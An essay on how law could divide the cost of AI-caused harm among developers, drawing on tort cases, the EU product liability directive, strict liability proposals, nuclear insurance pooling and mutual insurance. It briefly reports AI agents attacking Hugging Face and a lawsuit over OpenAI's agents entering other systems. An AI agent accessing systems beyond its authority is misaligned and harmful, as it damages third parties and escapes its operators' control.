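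The two rules cost the companies the same if all three can pay. They differ over who bears the risk that one can't.

They also give A different reasons to care about C. If each company owes only its own part, C's carelessness can save A money once the case reaches court. Say the judge raises C's part of the fault from 20% to 40% and lowers the others in proportion. A then owes $3.75 billion instead of $5 billion. Under joint and several liability A still pays $6.25 billion, because it must cover most of what C can't. So before anything goes wrong, A has a reason to want C to be careful and well insured. (If the harm happens only when all three rush, A has some reason to want this under either rule, since C's restraint would spare A the whole bill.)

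Neither rule does much to deter C, because a company that would go bankrupt over a $1 billion judgment loses no more from a $10 billion one.

Joint and several liability can be very hard on a rich company that was only slightly at fault, and most American states have limited or abolished it. In Texas it generally applies only to a defendant with more than half of the fault, so it would not apply to A, at exactly 50%, and the victims would lose their $2 billion. California keeps the rule for economic losses such as medical bills and lost wages, but not for pain and grief.

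### Two hunters and two hundred drug makers

Fault is harder to divide when nobody knows who caused the harm. In 1945 Charles Summers went quail hunting in California with two other men. When a bird flew up, both men fired towards him from 75 yards away, and a pellet lodged in his eye. It could have come from either gun. A plaintiff must normally prove who caused the injury, and Summers could not. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California held that both hunters had been careless. Because both would otherwise have escaped liability, the court made each liable for the whole injury unless he could show that his shot had not caused it.

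Judith Sindell had a harder case. Her mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell later developed a tumour. About 200 companies had made the drug from an identical formula, and after so many years nobody could tell which one had made her mother's pills. Only five of them were before the court, and perhaps none of those five had made the pills.

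In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California introduced market-share liability by four votes to three. If a plaintiff sued companies that had together sold a substantial share of a drug, each would owe a share of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills that harmed her. If the damages were $1 million, a company with 30% of the market would owe $300,000. Over thousands of cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done. The dissenting judges objected that a company might have to pay a plaintiff it had probably never harmed. In 1992, the Dutch Supreme Court instead let victims of the same drug claim their whole loss from any one maker.

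The rule in *Summers* could fit some AI cases, such as one where a criminal uses a chatbot to plan an attack on a waterworks, and only A and B had released models able to help, both without proper safeguards. Unlike drug makers, developers can keep records of who uses their products and how. Under *Summers*, a company with good records can clear itself, which gives every developer a reason to keep them, though doing so reduces users' privacy. Developers have no such records for models that people download and run on their own computers. Even a developer's own agents can be hard to trace. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

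Market-share liability fits AI badly because AI models differ in how dangerous they are, whereas every DES pill was equally dangerous. Suppose developer A has 60% of the customers and a carefully built model that attackers use to find 10 flaws a month, while developer B has 40% of the customers and a rushed model that attackers use to find 40. A would pay 60% of the damages if a court divided them by market share, but only 20% if it divided them by the number of flaws found. The court could use the number of flaws only if somebody had counted them.

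In the hospital case, all three companies contributed, so a court does not have to work out which of them did. American courts commonly treat such a harm as indivisible, and where joint and several liability still applies, each careless company can be liable for all the damages. The four-company version is less of a problem for courts than for philosophers. Under the American Law Institute's 2010 restatement of tort law, which many judges follow, an act can be a cause of harm even when the other acts would have been enough without it.

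The judges in *Sindell* also considered *Hall v. Du Pont* (1972), whose facts are closer to the AI industry's situation. Blasting caps had injured thirteen children, and nobody could say which company had made which cap. The six defendants made up nearly the whole American industry and had left some safety work to their trade association. The federal trial judge reasoned that they controlled the risk jointly, so each might have to prove that it had not made the caps. The *Sindell* judges refused to apply this reasoning to 200 drug makers whose standards came largely from the government. But there are only a few frontier AI developers, and three of them are setting up a Standards Authority. If its standards are too weak, victims could cite *Hall* against every member. Few courts have followed *Hall*, so the risk is modest, but it still gives members a reason to set good standards.

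### Europe's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law that left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive treats software as a product, even if customers only reach it over the internet, and treats its developer as the manufacturer. Injured people must prove that the product was defective, which usually means less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that the defect caused their injury. They do not have to prove that the developer was careless.

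When several companies are liable for the same damage, victims can claim the full amount from any one of them (joint and several liability), and a company that pays can then claim from the others. Neither contracts nor national laws may cap what victims can recover. If the liable companies are all bankrupt, governments may set up compensation schemes, preferably without using public money. A company's liability isn't reduced because a third party, such as a hacker, also helped cause the damage.

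In the hospital case, the families' simplest claim would be against the makers of the hospital programs, because a program with a security flaw can be defective. To win against A, B and C, they would have to show that a model is defective if attackers can find 40 flaws a month with it. In the good-faith version, each company would reply that 40 a month is safe. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products, but only products that people can be expected to use together, such as a smart thermostat and its app. Three rival models fit that description less well.

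Victims also need evidence that only the companies have. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar, 2025) warns that many AI labs disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for anyone to establish liability for harm, and proposes fuller safety documentation. The directive partly addresses this by requiring the company to disclose relevant evidence once a claim looks plausible. If the case is still too technical to prove in the usual way, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and the company must then disprove it.

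The directive has large gaps, however. It covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan Chase, which warned in October that customers who give an AI agent their passwords will bear any losses themselves. Companies can't claim under the directive, so Hugging Face could not have used it. A manufacturer isn't liable if it never put the product on the market or into service, which probably excludes many accidents during testing. It also isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although governments may remove this defence for some products. This defence could matter a great deal for AI, because researchers still have no reliable test for some of the dangers they fear most.

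The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a debate in the European Parliament in October over whether to bring it back. Socialists and Greens want a new liability law, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants it to cover testing and development too. The centre-right's Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But rules about how to build a model do not settle who compensates a widow. One supporter of a new law, Brando Benifei, also discusses the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain from developer to user, in an interview with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

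### American courts and bills

American victims mostly rely on state law. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (Tsalidis, 2026) reports that developers argue state product liability laws do not apply to their models. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother whose son had died by suicide proceed with product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI and Google. Since January 2026, California has also barred companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that their system caused the harm, or argue that others share the fault.

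Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question. The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed that lawsuit against OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law. The suit will settle little about who pays, because the group is seeking a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, not damages. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

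The next day, Senator Josh Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI and summed up the rule he wants as "if you break it, you pay for it" (quoted in Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). In 2025 he and Senator Dick Durbin had introduced a bill to let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law. California's main frontier AI law, also from 2025, lets the state fine developers up to $1 million per violation but gives injured people no new right to damages. Hawley's rule works well when one company causes the harm, but when three cause it together, what victims can recover still depends on whether their state keeps joint and several liability.

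### Paying for harm despite taking care

A company that blasts rock near houses must pay for cracked walls even if it took every precaution. Lawyers call this strict liability, and American courts apply it to activities that remain very dangerous however carefully people carry them out. Porcaro argues that advanced AI falls into this category, because care can't fully remove the risk it poses to digital infrastructure. In his view, courts therefore already have a rule for deciding who should pay.

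The Future of Life Institute would prefer to put the rule in a statute, and in July 2026 it published a model bill for state legislatures. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm that their models cause. In a short summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute gives the example of a model that helps someone develop a biological weapon. It argues that the most powerful companies can't be trusted to take reasonable care, and that a single failure could do more harm than any victim, business customer or insurer could absorb.

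Strict liability would change the companies' incentives most in the good-faith version of the hospital case. If victims must prove carelessness, A can defend itself by showing that it tested its own model properly, so it gains nothing by finding out what B and C are planning. Under strict liability, A must pay however well it tested, which gives it a strong reason to find out the total. The bill might not cover this case, though, because 20 deaths may not count as a catastrophe.

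The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies to compete with their customers. The worry about open source is serious, because a developer that lets anyone download a model can't withdraw it or watch how people use it. A small research group might stop publishing rather than risk a claim that could bankrupt it. The bill partly addresses this by covering only frontier developers. The worry about customers also makes sense, because if A must pay whenever a law firm misuses its model, A may prefer to sell legal advice itself and keep both control and profit.

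Courts may also hesitate to put AI in the same class as explosives. They usually reserve strict liability for activities that are not in common use, and more than a billion people use AI. Supporters of strict liability can reply that very few companies *train* frontier models. Another objection is that a developer would pay for all the harm it causes but receive only part of the benefit. If A's model saves a thousand patients by improving diagnosis, most of the benefit goes to them, so full liability could discourage A from offering a model that does more good than harm. This is a better reason to subsidise useful medical AI than to leave the people it injures to bear the cost.

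Support for new liability rules has come, unexpectedly, from an AI developer. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. OpenAI may risk little by suggesting this while no legislature is close to passing it, but his proposal makes the idea harder for other developers to dismiss.

Bankruptcy is a problem for any of these rules. If a company worth $50 billion causes a loss of $1 trillion, its owners lose at most $50 billion, so they have too little reason to prevent the other $950 billion of harm. One remedy is to make other companies responsible for what a bankrupt one can't pay.

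### How nuclear operators pay for one another

American nuclear operators have had such an arrangement for decades. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a nuclear power plant must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the pool has 95 reactors, so this second layer comes to about $15 billion. With the private insurance and a possible 5% surcharge, the total is a little over $16 billion. If that runs out, Congress must decide whether to provide more.

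If a nuclear accident cost $10 billion, private insurance would pay the first $500 million. The law assesses every reactor equally (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so the remaining $9.5 billion would come to $100 million for each of 95 reactors. A company with ten reactors would owe $1 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

Pooled liability gives operators a good reason to want one another to be careful, and it strengthens the case for paying for INPO's inspections, but it did not by itself lead operators to inspect one another. Congress added the second layer in 1975, at up to $5 million per reactor, and the industry founded INPO only after the accident at Three Mile Island four years later. That accident cost the insurers about $71 million, well within the private cover then available, so other operators did not have to contribute. An AI pool would probably need much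 larger contributions to change how companies behave.

Equal contributions also weaken each member's incentive to be careful. Suppose four AI developers share all losses equally, and one of them can save $100 million by skipping tests that would prevent $200 million of expected losses. Its share of those losses is only $50 million, so it skips the tests. Without the pool, it would have run them, provided it had enough money to pay its own claims. Economists call this moral hazard, and it is the main reason a pool needs to inspect its members and charge riskier ones more.

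### A mutual for AI developers

Legal scholars proposed two versions of such a pool for AI in 2025. Benjamin Gil Friedman's version would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages beyond what the company at fault could pay (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). He modelled it on the associations through which American insurers cover a failed insurer's claims.

Joint and several liability applies only to companies that helped cause the harm, while Friedman's plan would include the rest of the frontier industry. In the $10 billion example, the industry might also include two solvent developers, D and E, that had nothing to do with the loss. If the four solvent companies split C's unpaid $2 billion equally, each pays $500 million. A then pays $5.5 billion in total, B pays $3.5 billion, and the victims recover the full $10 billion. This gives D and E a reason to object when C cuts its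 safety work, though they may consider the arrangement unfair.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout (2025) proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophic risks. Companies would otherwise buy too little, because bankruptcy already protects their owners from the worst losses. Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual, owned by the few major developers it covers. Trout would not let a company meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but it did not fund the research.

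Trout accepts that insurance can make policyholders less careful. It reduces harm only if the insurer does enough to counter this, for instance by inspecting companies, charging risky ones more, refusing cover or paying for safety research. Insurers have sometimes done the opposite, underpricing cover to win customers or encouraging superficial compliance. A single mutual insurer would have no rivals to undercut. Trout expects insurance to help most when customers put little pressure on a company to prevent harm, as when its product harms strangers, and the hospital case fits that description well.

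A mutual that insured all three companies would also have a financial reason to add up the 40s. Separate insurers might each check one model and find it safe, but the mutual would have to pay for all 20 deaths, which would total $200 million at $10 million each. If a six-week delay cost one company $50 million, the mutual could pay that company to wait and still save $150 million. It would need antitrust advice first, because its owners are rivals.

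Members could influence one another through the mutual by voting for stricter inspections, refusing to admit reckless companies, or making a reckless member pay a larger part of its own claims. Because cover would be compulsory, a company that lost it would have to stop or find another insurer. As with a standards body, the largest members might use these powers against smaller rivals, though independent directors and published prices would help prevent this.

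Nobody knows how to price the risk accurately. Insurers have little experience of large AI accidents, and the next model may be dangerous in ways the last one was not. A rough price can still be useful if it is higher for companies that do less testing. A mutual that charged every member the same would repeat the weakness of the nuclear pool.

### Losses beyond any pool

A pool of a few AI companies would be much smaller than one of 95 nuclear reactors, and its members may all run short of money at the same time. Nuclear plants usually keep selling electricity after an accident elsewhere, but after an AI catastrophe, investors might abandon every developer and governments might ban the product. A promise to pay later could then be worthless when victims needed the money. Companies could pay into the pool in advance, but that would tie up a lot of money.

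Even a well-funded pool could be far too small. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10% or more if organisations and governments carry on as usual. These figures are average opinions, not measured frequencies. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Five developers contributing $20 billion each could just cover a $100 billion loss. A million deaths valued at $10 million each would come to $10 trillion, a hundred times the size of that pool.

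Nobody can sue over a disaster that kills everyone. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, proposes charging companies extra for smaller accidents that reveal the danger of a much larger one. If an accident shows that the company also ran a one-in-a-thousand risk of an uninsurable $1 trillion disaster, the court would add $1 billion to the damages. Companies would then have to pay for the risk before the larger disaster happened. But this works only if smaller accidents come first and reveal the danger clearly.

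The law can sometimes compensate people who were not yet born when a company did wrong. Judith Sindell's injury began before her birth, when her mother took the drug. But she was born soon afterwards, and the companies she sued still existed. Under the European directive, victims normally lose their right to claim ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. So if a flaw that company A left in hospital software leads to a death 30 years later, the family will usually have no claim under the directive.

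Developers could pay into a trust for later victims. If the trust earned 3% a year after inflation, $1 billion paid in today would be worth about $4.4 billion in 50 years. Somebody would still have to decide which future injuries AI had caused, and which present companies should pay for them.
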